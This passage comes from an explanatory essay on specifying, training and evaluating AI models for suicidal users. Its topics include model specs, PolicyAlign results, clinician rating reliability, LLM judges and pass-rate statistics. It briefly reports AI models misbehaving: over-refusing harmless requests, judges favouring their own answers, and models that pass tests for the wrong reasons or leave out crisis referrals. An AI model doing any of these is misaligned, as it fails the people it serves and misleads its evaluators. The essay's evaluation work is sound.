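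| Exceptions | The user describes a past crisis and says it is over, or asks about suicide for study or fiction. If the user fears for someone else, the reply explains how to get help for that person. |
| Conflicts | These rules outrank the user's wishes and all the service's other instructions. If it is unclear whether the trigger applies, the reply asks directly about suicidal intent and includes the crisis line's number. |

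A psychiatrist can dispute every line of this specification. For instance, the last sentence of the forbidden actions is there because a user could otherwise learn a lethal dose by claiming to be writing a novel. The conflicts entry most affects the balance between missed emergencies and unnecessary referrals, because it requires the assistant to give out the crisis line's number whenever it is in doubt.

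### Two cases it leaves open

Suppose a user writes, "I've decided to stop dialysis. I know what that means." This person has a plan that will end in death, so the trigger seems to apply, and the assistant would give the number of a crisis line. But patients may refuse treatment that keeps them alive, and the right people to talk to are probably the kidney team, though depression can also lead to such a decision. The wording of the trigger does not settle what the assistant should do, so the psychiatrist has to decide.

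Another user writes, "I rang the crisis line last week and gave up after forty minutes on hold. I'm not doing that again. I still have the tablets." The trigger clearly applies, so the assistant must open with the emergency number. If the user refuses to call, the assistant can follow the specification by repeating the number in every reply. A clinician would try something else, such as asking who is nearby or whether the tablets could go somewhere out of reach, but the specification does not distinguish between these replies.

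The psychiatrist could close both gaps with another sentence or two, but someone would then find a third gap. OpenAI compares its document to a written constitution, which can't anticipate every case and needs something like case law to supplement it.

### The developer's own specification

The health service's page would shape the assistant, and so would the specification from the company that trained the underlying model. The psychiatrist needs to know how the two relate.

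The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. The Model Spec is now based on five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), care includes following relevant social and professional norms. A psychiatrist would want to know which norms those are. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) observes that the five values frequently conflict, and complains that many of the new examples have answers too obvious to teach much about difficult cases.

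OpenAI settles conflicts between instructions through what it calls the chain of command. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the version of October 2025, sets out five levels of authority, and Mowshowitz finds the hierarchy essentially unchanged in the new version. From highest to lowest, they are:

- Root: OpenAI's fixed rules, which nobody can override in a conversation.
- System: OpenAI's rules that may vary with the product or the user's age.
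- Developer: instructions from whoever builds the product, in this case the health service.
- User: requests from the person typing, and defaults that this person can explicitly switch off.
- Guideline: defaults that context alone can override.

The level of a rule can matter as much as its wording. If the only referral rule were a user-level default, a suicidal user could switch it off by writing "no hotlines, please". The service avoids this by putting the rule in its own instructions, which outrank the user's. A rule's level can also change between versions, as it did in October 2026 when OpenAI moved its rule about controlling the side effects of a model's actions from root level to user level.

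Root rules mostly forbid things, and under the 2025 text a model should default to inaction when two of them conflict. That default makes sense when someone asks for help with a weapon, but when someone has just taken an overdose, inaction is the failure the psychiatrist wants to prevent. The service's specification therefore has to state what the model should do when it is unsure.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its document a constitution. The version it published in January 2026 relies more on explaining reasons and cultivating judgment than on rules, although it contains a few absolute prohibitions. It also says that Claude should point users to emergency services or give basic safety information when life is at risk, and companies building on Claude cannot remove this protection. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with the Model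 Spec's rules of action. A description of character is harder to approve by the two-reader test, since readers can agree that a model should be wise and still disagree about how it should reply to the dialysis patient. But a model with good judgment might handle that patient better than a model following a rule written for other patients.

### How text becomes behavior

The simplest way to use a specification is to put it in the instructions that the model reads before each conversation. Developers also train models on specifications, and *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) describes several methods. In Anthropic's original constitutional method, a model criticizes and revises its own replies using written principles, and further training rewards the replies that an AI judge prefers under those principles.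 Another method teaches the model to reason through the safety specification before it answers. A third breaks the specification into yes-or-no statements about a reply, which for the health assistant could include "gives the number of a crisis line", and turns the answers into a reward.

A person or model has to interpret the specification during training. *Mind the Gap* (2026) explains that when principles conflict or leave something out, annotators and training algorithms have considerable discretion over how to resolve the problem. If the dialysis message came up in training, whoever scored the replies would in effect write the missing rule, and the psychiatrist might never find out.

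Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyAlign*, tried to train models from a written policy without any human examples. The method has three steps:

1. A strong language model reads the policy and writes many requests that would violate it.
2. The model in training answers each request twice, once with the policy in front of it and once without. The researchers keep the requests where the policy makes the most difference. They measure this by how much more probable the model, without the policy, finds its own answer than the answer it gave with the policy.
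3. The model answers the remaining requests without the policy. At each word, training nudges its probabilities toward those of a copy that can see the policy. The model gradually learns to behave as if it were reading the text.

The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with a general safety policy based on guidance from NIST, the US standards institute. The attacks come from a benchmark of adversarial requests about national security and public safety. The harmless requests, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process, resemble dangerous ones.

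| Method | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| No policy | 61.0% | 94.4% |
| Policy in the instructions | 43.2% | 85.2% |
| Training on example answers | 17.8% | 81.6% |
| PolicyAlign | 15.4% | 88.8% |

The written policy clearly changed what the model did, and training the model on it worked much better than putting it in the instructions. The gap was smaller in a model twice the size, where putting the policy in the instructions cut successful attacks from 46.4% to 16.6% and PolicyAlign cut them to 7.2%. Larger models may therefore need less training to follow a written policy. On the smaller model, even the best method let about one attack in seven succeed and made the model refuse more harmless requests than before.

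Wu and colleagues also trained the smaller model on a medical policy they adapted from the American Medical Association's Principles of Medical Ethics. On a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5, the average harmfulness of its answers to dangerous medical requests fell from 1.75 to 1.10, while its score on medical exam questions fell from 58.9% to 57.3%. This is encouraging for professions that already have written codes, but it is weak evidence about the health assistant, because the training requests came from imaginary users trying to break the policy and a good answer was usually a refusal. A suicidal user isn't breaking any policy, and a refusal may be the worst possible reply. The tests also used only single messages, and Wu and colleagues assume a clear policy, though they acknowledge that real ones may be long, ambiguous or overlapping.

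OpenAI, with far larger models and more elaborate training, admits that its models do not fully follow the Model Spec either. It gives four reasons, each of which could affect the health assistant:

- Training lags behind the text. OpenAI usually writes the Model Spec to describe behavior up to three months ahead of its current models.
- Training can accidentally teach something that contradicts the text, for example if raters reward replies that comfort the user and omit the referral.
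- Training cannot cover every situation, and some unusual ones appear only when millions of people use the product.
- A model can give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons. It might learn to react to the word "suicide" and miss a user who writes "everyone will be better off by Friday".

### Testing the text itself

Zhang and colleagues looked for faults in specifications by making models choose between two good things. They drew 150,000 random pairs from 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, and had language models write requests in which the two values conflicted. In one, a user wants a paragraph telling the company's board, without caveats, that a move to cloud computing will "definitely" halve its costs. Helping the user conflicts with what is good for the business. The researchers also wrote versions in which the user strongly favored one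 value, which makes it harder for a model to stay neutral. They produced more than 410,000 scenarios and analyzed a varied subset of about 300,000.

Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered each request. Another model scored every answer from 0 to 6 on how strongly it favored each of two values. For each value, the researchers calculated the standard deviation of the twelve scores, a measure of how spread out they are, and took the larger result as the scenario's disagreement. If six models scored 1 and six scored 5, the disagreement would be 2. The researchers counted 1.5 or more as high, which guarantees that at least two models were at least three points apart. In more than 220,000 scenarios at least one pair of models differed significantly, and in more than 70,000 most of the models did.

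Disagreement between companies proves little about any specification, since the companies may want different things. So the researchers took five OpenAI models, which share one specification, and used three automated judges, which are also language models, to check their answers against it. The table shows the majority verdicts on 1,000 scenarios of each kind. An answer counts as a failure if the judges found it non-compliant or ambiguous.

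| OpenAI's five models | Random scenarios | All twelve models disagreed strongly | OpenAI's models disagreed strongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| All passed | 76.1% | 39.3% | 17.9% |
| At least one failed | 23.9% | 60.7% | 82.1% |
| All failed | 1.1% | 3.6% | 5.1% |

The last row is the most informative about the specification itself. Five very different answers ought to include an acceptable one, so when all five models fail, the specification may not allow an acceptable answer. In some cases the researchers found a plain contradiction. For example, answering a risky but possibly legitimate research question broke a safety rule, while refusing broke the rule to assume good intentions.

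They also found the kind of gap shown in the example of the user with the tablets. Someone in a dangerous situation asked how to build a weapon for self-defense. All the OpenAI models rightly refused to explain how to make a gun, but only some suggested safer ways to protect oneself. The judges passed them all. A psychiatrist would see a large difference between those replies, just as clinicians counted missing steps toward help in *DistressBench*.

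How common such faults are depends on who is judging. In the scenarios with the most disagreement among OpenAI's models, all five failed 9.7% of the time by majority vote, but 49.4% of the time if one judge's objection was enough. Each pair of judges agreed on 68% to 77% of answers. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.42, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Many disputes were about what the text meant. When a model explained loan decisions with a simplified example, Claude 4 Sonnet accepted the answer as educational, while o3 called it financial advice without the required disclaimer. Clinicians will recognize the same argument about the line between medical information and medical advice.

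These percentages do not describe ordinary use, because the researchers built the scenarios to cause conflict. The scenarios also contain too few dangerous requests, since the models that wrote them often refused to produce any. OpenAI has since revised the specification and released newer models. But the method would still suit a health service, which could try it on a small scale with several clinicians. Each could read the draft, reply to the same 30 borderline messages and mark the others' replies as inside or outside the rules. Where they disagree, either the wording needs work or the profession has no settled answer.

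### Turning clinical knowledge into limits

Requirements gathered from clinicians may not be testable. The University of York's *Validation of safety requirements* recommends using interviews and simulations to gather clinicians' requirements, then getting feedback on a prototype. Its example is an intensive care infusion pump that adjusts drug doses by itself. The requirements include letting clinicians override the pump and avoiding "alert fatigue or overload". A tester can quickly check the override, but can't check the alert requirement until someone decides how many alerts per shift are too many.

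The work can also wear experts out. The teaching specialists whom Szymanski and colleagues observed grew tired of repetitive tasks and worried about what would happen to their knowledge once it became training data. They took part largely because they trusted the institution, believed in the project and wanted to shape a tool for their own community. This was one university team with a low-risk product, but a service that wants a psychiatrist's attention for months should probably agree with them in advance on how it will use their contributions. It should also ask for things clinicians are used to providing, such as a list of what must never happen to a patient.

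In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) did this for the AI Clinician, which recommends treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors treat sepsis with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, and they often disagree about the doses. The AI Clinician learned its doses from the records of past intensive-care patients through reinforcement learning, which rewarded it according to whether patients survived. Every four hours it chooses one of 25 dose combinations, with five levels for each treatment. As with the health assistant, nobody wrote its policy.

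The team, which included intensive-care doctors and safety engineers, used expert opinion and published research to define four clinical hazards. They expressed the hazards as unsafe scenarios, each combining a patient's condition with a dose. One such scenario might be withholding vasopressors from a patient whose blood pressure is dangerously low. An intensive-care doctor can judge whether that scenario is unsafe without knowing anything about reinforcement learning, and a computer can count how often a system produces it.

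The team compared the AI Clinician's recommendations with the doctors' actual decisions, using records from MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care patients in Boston. The AI made fewer hazardous decisions than the doctors in three of the four scenarios, and in the fourth the difference was not statistically significant. The team then changed the reward to penalize hazardous doses and retrained the system. The new version was safer by these measures and performed about as well overall.

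The comparison with doctors is less secure than the comparison between the two versions. A doctor may have had a good reason, missing from the database, for a dose that looks hazardous. The team selected the data to reduce this problem but could not rule it out. The performance figures are estimates from old records, since no patient in the study received the treatment that the AI recommended. And because the team trained the second version to avoid the same four hazards that they used to test it, we can infer little from its improvement about how it would handle hazards outside that list.

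A psychiatrist could write similar limits for the health assistant. One limit might be that every reply to a user with a stated plan and the means at hand must include a route to human help. A computer could not check this by simple counting, because someone has to decide whether the user's words amount to a plan and whether the reply contains a real route to help.

### What the psychiatrist approves

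The psychiatrist who approves a specification accepts the rightness claim exactly as worded, including the harm that wording predictably causes. Under the illustrative text, some people who are only sad will get a crisis number they did not want, and some novelists will get a less useful answer. The psychiatrist also accepts every reply the text permits, even a poor one like the repeated phone number. If the text does not cover a situation, the sign-off should either exclude it or name who decides it.

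The approval applies to one version of the service's text and depends on the developer's text it builds on. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record changes to the Model Spec in September, October and December 2025 and in August 2026, before the larger revision in October 2026. The October 2025 change extended the section on self-harm to signs of delusions and mania, which a psychiatrist would want to review. Outside experts sometimes see such changes early, as when OpenAI had the American Psychological Association review a draft of its rules for users under 18.

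The specification determines what testers should look for, but it is not evidence that the assistant follows it. OpenAI has published test scenarios meant to cover as many statements in its Model Spec as possible. The psychiatrist can likewise ask the health service for several test conversations for each line of the specification. If nobody can write a conversation in which the assistant would violate a particular line, that line is too vague to approve.

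## Worked examples and expert ratings

Most psychiatrists could read a language model's reply to a suicidal user and say what is wrong with it, though few could say whether the model is safe for suicidal users in general. Reviewing replies is familiar work, because clinicians learn from cases and discuss them with colleagues, and it requires no knowledge of how the model produced the reply. It also covers cases that a psychiatrist might not foresee when writing a specification, such as a user who has given up on the crisis line and still has the tablets. A psychiatrist reading that conversation would easily see that repeating the crisis line's number is not enough.

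A worked example consists of a case, a response and an expert's judgment of the response. Developers use them to train models, and testers use them to measure how good a model's responses are. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) trace training on human feedback to the observation that people can often recognize a good answer to a task they could not define. But one expert's verdict on one response isn't enough for a sign-off. Someone also has to work out how many cases would support a claim about the model, and whether other qualified people would have given the same verdicts.

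### From a case to a score

Turning verdicts into a score takes five steps:

1. Someone writes the cases. Jafari and colleagues crossed three levels of severity with three levels of directness, so some of their imaginary users describe their symptoms openly and others barely hint at them. Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, took published descriptions of patients with psychosis and had a language model rewrite them as messages from the patient.
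2. Models respond. Testers collect single replies, or have a second model play the user and continue the conversation.
3. Experts apply a rubric, a list of criteria for scoring a response. A criterion may be a yes-or-no question, such as whether the reply suggests professional help, or a scale from 1 to 5 for a quality such as empathy.
4. Someone combines the ratings, by majority vote, by averaging or by having the raters talk until they agree.
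5. An automated judge applies the rubric to more responses than the experts could read. Developers either give an existing model the rubric as instructions or train one on the experts' decisions.

The rubric deserves the psychiatrist's closest attention. *ExecRubrics* (2026) cites older assessment research which found that raters interpret vague criteria differently or fall back on an overall impression. A precise rubric can set a standard that clinicians themselves don't meet. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) paired each of 2,500 Chinese medical cases with 30 yes-or-no criteria. When physicians answered 285 of the cases and other physicians marked the answers, the average answer met about 10 criteria. If an assistant meets half the criteria on a test, a psychiatrist can't tell whether that is alarming without knowing how clinicians score on the same test.

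### OpenAI's clinician reviews

In October 2025, OpenAI described the largest published exercise of this kind on mental-health crises. It used its guides to ideal and undesired replies, which it calls taxonomies, as the standard. Psychiatrists and psychologists rated more than 1,800 responses to difficult conversations, comparing the updated GPT-5 with older models.

| Type of conversation | Responses rated | Reduction in undesired responses, compared with GPT-4o |
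|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 677 | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 630 | 52% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 507 | 42% |

These are substantial improvements, but OpenAI gives only the reduction, not the rates. A fall of 52% could mean that undesired responses went from 40% to 19% or from 4% to 2%, and a psychiatrist might approve the assistant in only one of these cases. OpenAI also chose the conversations because models tended to fail on them, so even the rates would not describe ordinary use.

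In an OpenAI test on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, an automated judge found that 91% of the new model's responses complied with the guide, up from 77% for the previous version of GPT-5. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a narrower test, in which a judge checks only for content that OpenAI's policies forbid. The share of responses without such content rose from 87.4% to 93.3% when users expressed an intention to harm themselves, and from 80.5% to 89.0% when they asked for instructions. A reply could presumably pass this test without mentioning human help, so the test covers only part of what the health assistant has to do.

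### HealthBench and its successors

OpenAI built its general health test, HealthBench, in a similar way. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, 262 doctors from 60 countries helped create 5,000 medical conversations. Doctors wrote criteria for each conversation and assigned points to each criterion. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 grades responses against these criteria.

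*PatientAgentBench* (Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) notes that only 14% of the rubric's criteria are reusable, because physicians wrote each of the others for one specific conversation. This makes the rubric precise but hard to apply to a new product. *GAPS* (2025) objects that the physicians gave no transparent reason for weighting one element above another. The weighting matters a great deal for the health assistant, because a response that omits the emergency number can still earn points for being accurate and polite.

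*HealthBench Professional*, a later version, tests conversations that clinicians have with ChatGPT about their own work. Three or more physicians wrote and revised each rubric over three rounds. The test has 525 cases, according to *InclusionMed* (2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that GPT-5.4 outscored physicians who had unlimited time and internet access. But the questions come from professionals rather than patients in distress, which makes the test less relevant to the psychiatrist's problem. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (September 2026) presents a test that is in some ways closer to that problem, and more than 80 licensed mental-health experts helped develop it. OpenAI says earlier tests concentrated on emergencies, and it designed this one to also cover everyday stress, relationships and support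 for other people. A good overall score would therefore be only weak evidence of how a model handles emergencies, so the psychiatrist should ask for those results separately.

### Correcting agreement for chance

The 71% to 77% agreement among OpenAI's clinicians is raw agreement, and some of it would occur even if they had guessed. Inter-rater reliability measures how far independent raters agree, usually after a correction for chance. The best-known measure for two raters is Cohen's kappa:

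kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

On this scale, 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Suppose two psychiatrists each rate 200 replies as acceptable or unacceptable and agree on 150 (75%). Their score on this scale depends on how often they use each label.

| | Each accepts 50% of replies | Each accepts 80% of replies |
|---|---|---|
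| Both accept | 75 | 135 |
| Both reject | 75 | 15 |
| They disagree | 50 | 50 |
| Chance agreement | 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 50% | 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% |
| Kappa | (0.75 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.50 | (0.75 − 0.68) / 0.32 = 0.22 |

When each psychiatrist accepts half the replies, the second also rejects 75 of the 100 that the first rejects. When each accepts 80%, the second rejects only 15 of the 40 that the first rejects. In the second case, most of their agreement is about replies that nobody was worried about, but the purpose of a safety review is to examine the others.

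OpenAI does not report how often its clinicians called a response undesirable, so nobody outside the company can calculate kappa from its figures. With the splits in the table, 71% to 77% agreement could mean a kappa from 0.09 to 0.54. OpenAI calls the reliability "fair". On the scale that Reese and colleagues use, that word means a kappa between 0.21 and 0.40, but OpenAI does not say which scale it meant.

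Other studies measure agreement differently, so ranking these studies by their headline percentages gives the wrong order. Vatanparvar and colleagues report that their automated judges and clinicians agreed 79% to 93% of the time, but they count scores within one point of each other on a five-point scale as agreement. By that measure, two people picking scores at random would agree 52% of the time.

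### Six clinicians who mostly agreed

VERA-MH is an open test of how chatbots respond to people at risk of suicide. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) examines whether clinicians could apply the test's rubric consistently. The authors work for Spring Health, the mental-health company that developed the test.

Three chatbots held a total of 90 conversations with simulated users. Clinicians had written ten user profiles, which varied in how much danger the person was in and how openly they spoke about it. Six of the company's psychologists and therapists rated the conversations, with three raters per conversation, without knowing which chatbot they were reading. The rubric covers whether the chatbot notices possible risk, asks about it directly, guides the user to human care, holds a supportive conversation and respects the limits of AI. A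 form with 30 specific items determines which of four labels each of these five aspects gets, from "best practice" to "high potential for harm", with "not relevant" for users who show no risk. The most serious item decides the label, so a chatbot that is warm and attentive but gives no crisis resource when one is needed gets the worst label for guiding the user to care.

Reliability was 0.77 on Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to kappa but works for more than two raters. This figure reflects agreement beyond chance. In the published counts, pairs of clinicians gave the same label 83% of the time, while chance alone would produce about 28% with four labels in regular use. With just two labels, one of them used 80% of the time, the same 83% agreement would have given a reliability of about 0.47.

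All three clinicians agreed on about three quarters of the labels, but the remaining disagreements were often serious. When two clinicians differed, the most common combination was "best practice" and "high potential for harm", because a different answer to one rubric item can move the label from one end of the scale to the other. Disagreement reached 34% on guiding users to human care, the behavior the psychiatrist has to approve.

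The clinicians' ratings of how openly a simulated user spoke matched the intended level only 36.5% of the time, and the clinicians found the users' writing style only somewhat realistic. Agreement about these conversations may not carry over to real ones, particularly those with people who only hint at danger.

### Three psychiatrists who mostly did not

Jafari and colleagues got a very different result. Three certified psychiatrists rated 360 single replies from four language models on eight five-point scales. Two scales covered the severity and likelihood of harm, and the other six covered qualities such as correctness, empathy and how clearly the model stated its limits. The psychiatrists practiced using the scales and discussed them in a 90-minute session beforehand.

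The reliability of the three psychiatrists' scores, measured by intraclass correlation, ranged from 0.09 to 0.30. This measure is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between replies, and values below 0.40 usually count as poor. Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores raised the overall figure from 0.27 to 0.53, which still counts only as fair.

The psychiatrists also disagreed more about higher-stakes replies. Their scores differed from their shared mean by an average of 0.60 points for replies that risked supporting suicidal thoughts and 0.57 for self-harm, compared with 0.46 for replies about ADHD. Jafari and colleagues describe suicide and self-harm as the areas of greatest disagreement, although their results show marginally more disagreement about replies that risked reinforcing hallucinations.

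Reliability was lowest on boundaries, the scale for how clearly a reply states the limits of AI. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2, including 163 of the 170 that another psychiatrist had given a 4. Each had consistently applied a clear but different standard. In interviews afterwards, the strict psychiatrist explained that a high score required the model to remind the user explicitly that it was an AI and not a professional. The lenient one was satisfied if the reply did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

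The psychiatrists also differed more broadly in their interviews. One asked first whether a reply could hurt someone. Another worried that a safe but cold reply would make the user close the chat and not try again. The third paid most attention to culture and to how little information a chatbot has about the user. One of them said, "There's no blood test for a good response," and no outcome could show which of them was right.

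### Why the two studies differ

| | Bentley and colleagues | Jafari and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | Six psychologists and therapists from one company | Three psychiatrists chosen for their different backgrounds |
| Material | 90 conversations of up to 20 turns | 360 single replies |
| Rubric | 30 specific items leading to four labels | Eight scales from 1 to 5 |
| Preparation | Training, then feedback after every 30 conversations | One 90-minute session |
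| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.77 | 0.15 overall |

The last row shows that different statistics don't fully explain the gap. The rubric is the most likely explanation. Clinicians can check whether a chatbot asked directly about suicidal thoughts, but whether they give it a 3 or a 4 for empathy depends on what each of them expects. Reese and colleagues also used specific questions, seven of which had yes-or-no answers, and their two raters reached a kappa of 0.80 on replies to users with psychosis.

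But a checklist can produce agreement by deciding disputed questions in advance. The VERA-MH rubric classes a failure to remind the user that the chatbot is an AI as "suboptimal but low potential for harm". If Jafari's strict and lenient psychiatrists had used it, they would probably have given the same rating, and the strict one would still have thought the rubric too forgiving. Bentley and colleagues based the rubric on clinical guidelines and on comments from outside experts and people who had experienced suicidal thoughts, so its choices are not arbitrary. Still, the 0.77 shows only that trained clinicians can apply this standard consistently, not that their profession shares it.

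Training probably helped too, although it is hard to say how much. Jafari and colleagues argue that long calibration sessions can make experts conform, so that their ratings no longer reflect independent judgment. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026), ten physicians with written guidelines but no joint calibration marked answers to exam-style questions and reached an average kappa of 0.61. The physicians had a reference answer, which suggests that experts can agree reasonably well without much training when a question has a known answer, but there is no reference answer for how to talk to someone who wants to die.

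Bentley and colleagues acknowledge that a shared employer may have inflated their figure, since coworkers learn the same procedures and attitude to risk. Jafari and colleagues instead chose psychiatrists who differed in specialty, theoretical approach and the patients they saw. With only three raters, one person with unusual standards can also lower the figure considerably.

Poor reliability can also have a statistical cause. Like kappa, the intraclass correlation is low when nearly everything gets the same score, because raters have little real variation to agree about. In Jafari's study, the psychiatrist with the strict view of boundaries gave average scores of 4.73 and 4.78 out of 5 on the two harm scales. If most replies really were similar in harmfulness, the poor reliability on these scales would partly reflect the choice of replies. (The paper is inconsistent about whether a high score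 on these scales means more harm or less.) Similarity among the replies would not explain the poor reliability on the boundaries scale, where the psychiatrists' averages were 1.7 points apart.

Nobody has changed one of these factors while holding the others fixed, so we can't say how much each contributed. A health service could run such a test cheaply for its own assistant. It could give three psychiatrists from different institutions the checklist and the same 50 conversations, then ask them whether the assistant did what each item describes and, separately, whether they would accept the reply for their own patient. If the psychiatrists agree with each other on the first question but not on the second, rewording the checklist won't resolve their disagreement.

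### Extending the experts' judgment

One psychiatrist might read a few hundred conversations, but a test may need thousands, so a developer can hire more clinicians. *SafeMed-R1* (Ding, Bian and colleagues, 2026) describes 160 physicians who reviewed 362,130 medical questions with worked-out reasoning over two months. The team kept 311,088 of these to train a Chinese medical model. At least two licensed clinicians approved each one, and the team recorded its scores and edits. A psychiatrist could trace any training example back to the people who approved it, which is much more than most developers offer.

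The scale raises doubts about how carefully anyone read the material. Each item that survived had two approvals, so the physicians averaged about 3,900 approvals each, or 64 a day with no days off. Ninety percent of them were still residents, and the main paper doesn't report how much they agreed. The clinical questions were also multiple-choice, unlike a conversation with a frightened patient. The model's score on the team's own safety test did rise from 65 to 79 after it trained on the examples, and to 81 after further training against hostile requests. But the team had organized the test and part of the training data around the same kinds of risk.

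Automated judges cost far less than clinicians and, on average, agree with them about as well as clinicians agree with one another. In the VERA-MH study, reliability was 0.81 between a GPT-4o judge and the clinicians' majority verdict, and 0.77 among the clinicians themselves. The judge had an easier target, because a majority verdict is steadier than any individual's. When Bentley and colleagues treated the judge as one more rater, reliability was 0.76, almost the same as without it. The best judge that Philipp and colleagues tested reached a kappa of 0.69 with the physicians' consensus, compared with 0.71 for a physician. For HealthBench, *Health-SCORE* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 matched or exceeded the average physician's agreement in five of seven themes. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) repeated part of that check and got nearly the same result as OpenAI.

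A judge can agree well with clinicians overall and still be consistently stricter or more lenient than they are. Zheng and colleagues' GPT-5.1 judge marked 36.9% of the criteria as met, while two groups of physicians marked 51.0% and 54.3% as met for the same responses. The rankings of the models changed little, so a strict judge may be adequate for choosing between two assistants, but not for deciding whether one of them reaches a pass mark of 98%. A small model that Zheng and colleagues trained on physicians' decisions agreed with both groups better than GPT-5.1 did.

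A judge can err in different directions on different parts of the same rubric. The GPT-4o judge in the VERA-MH study was more often too harsh than too lenient on guiding users to human care, but the reverse on asking them directly about risk. Across the four judges Bentley and colleagues tried, sensitivity to "high potential for harm" ranged from 77% to 85%, so the judges missed 15% to 23% of the behavior that the clinicians considered most dangerous. The judges were also very consistent when they rated the same conversations again, so running one five times will not reveal most of its mistakes.

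Philipp and colleagues also found that four of the five models they could check rated their own answers more favorably than judges from other model families did. Physicians declined to judge more often as the questions got harder, but seven of the nine model judges almost never declined. The health service should use a judge from a different company than the one that made its assistant, and it should not expect the judge to indicate which cases need a psychiatrist.

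#### What judges overlook

The most worrying weakness for this assistant is that LLM judges often miss what a response leaves out. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) studied judges that check notes of medical consultations against the transcript. They compared pairs of notes that were identical except for one error and measured how often a judge gave the flawed note a lower score, where 0.5 is a coin flip. Across eight designs, the results were 0.79 to 0.94 when the error was something added or altered, but 0.50 to 0.63 when a fact was missing. Rewording the instructions or having several judges vote did not make the judges usable.

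Giving the judge something definite to look for helped. It began to find omissions when it listed the facts in the transcript and then checked the note for each one, although the better of two versions still flagged only 37% of the notes that had an omission. These were clinical notes, and judges may do better or worse on conversations with patients. But omission is a typical failure in a crisis, as *DistressBench* showed, and Vatanparvar and colleagues report that even the strongest models sometimes omitted crisis resources in an emergency.

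A good rubric already does part of what Fox and colleagues recommend. An item such as "gives the number of a crisis line that operates where the user lives" lets the judge check for a possible omission. The judge will do worst on omissions that nobody thought to list, such as failing to ask whether the tablets could be put out of reach. The psychiatrist should look for these by reading a random sample of the conversations that the judge passed as well as the ones it failed, and add an item to the rubric for each new kind of omission.

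### Approving what a colleague would refuse

Suppose the psychiatrist approves a reply that is warm, asks about suicidal thoughts and gives the right number, but never mentions that it comes from an AI. Jafari's lenient psychiatrist would agree, and the strict one would refuse. Averaging their scores would describe a standard that neither of them holds. The approval still shows that a qualified clinician has seen the reply and is prepared to defend it, but not that the profession would accept it. A user or a court might later hear from a colleague who would have rejected it.

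Asking more clinicians will show how common the objection is, but the service still has to decide what to do about it. A majority rule lets through replies that one clinician in three considers harmful, while giving every clinician a veto lets the strictest one decide. In Jafari's study, a veto on any boundaries score of 2 or less would have rejected at least 332 of the 360 replies. A sensible compromise is to allow vetoes only for a short list of dangerous failures, such as giving information about methods or offering no route to human help, and to settle matters of style by majority.

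Jafari and colleagues suggest that raters state their clinical approach before they begin, that studies report reliability separately for each quality, and that strong disagreement trigger human review or more cautious behavior. For a product with a known purpose, they would also give more weight to experts whose approach suits that purpose. The health service can do this more easily than the developer of a general chatbot, since it knows who its patients are. It should still include a psychiatrist who is likely to object, because a panel chosen for its agreement would have high reliability but miss the objection.

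The sign-off then has to record the dissent. An entry under remaining risk might read: "Three psychiatrists from different institutions each read the same 300 conversations. Two accepted every reply. The third refused 24, all because the assistant gave a crisis number without asking whether the user was alone." Readers can then see what risk the approving psychiatrist accepted, and the service can check with its developers whether the assistant could ask that question.

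## What a passed test suite shows

Once psychiatrists have settled which replies they would accept, testers can measure how often the assistant gives one. They usually do this with a test suite, a fixed collection of cases with a rule for passing or failing each. This is a form of behavioral evaluation, which examines a system's outputs and actions but not its internals. Suppose the assistant sends the user to human help in all 500 simulated emergencies. It could still miss some emergencies, because an assistant that misses one in 200 has about an 8% chance of a perfect score on 500 cases.

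### How many passes are enough

Let p be the share of emergencies that the assistant would miss in the long run. It handles one emergency correctly with probability 1 − p, and n independent emergencies in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. By convention, testers rule out a value of p if it would produce a result this good no more than 5% of the time. For a perfect score, that means:

(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, or n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

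The assistant has to pass 2,995 cases without a failure before testers can be "95% confident" that its miss rate is below 1 in 1,000. This means that an assistant with a miss rate of 1 in 1,000 or worse would pass all 2,995 cases at most one time in 20, not that there is a 95% chance that this assistant's miss rate is lower.

A shortcut called the rule of three gives nearly the same answer: n cases without a failure rule out failure rates above about 3/n. It works because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small, so n is roughly 3/p. A psychiatrist can apply the rule to any test report with no failures. The 500 passes, for example, rule out miss rates above 0.6%, or about one in 167.

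If the assistant fails once, testers have to add the probability of exactly one failure:

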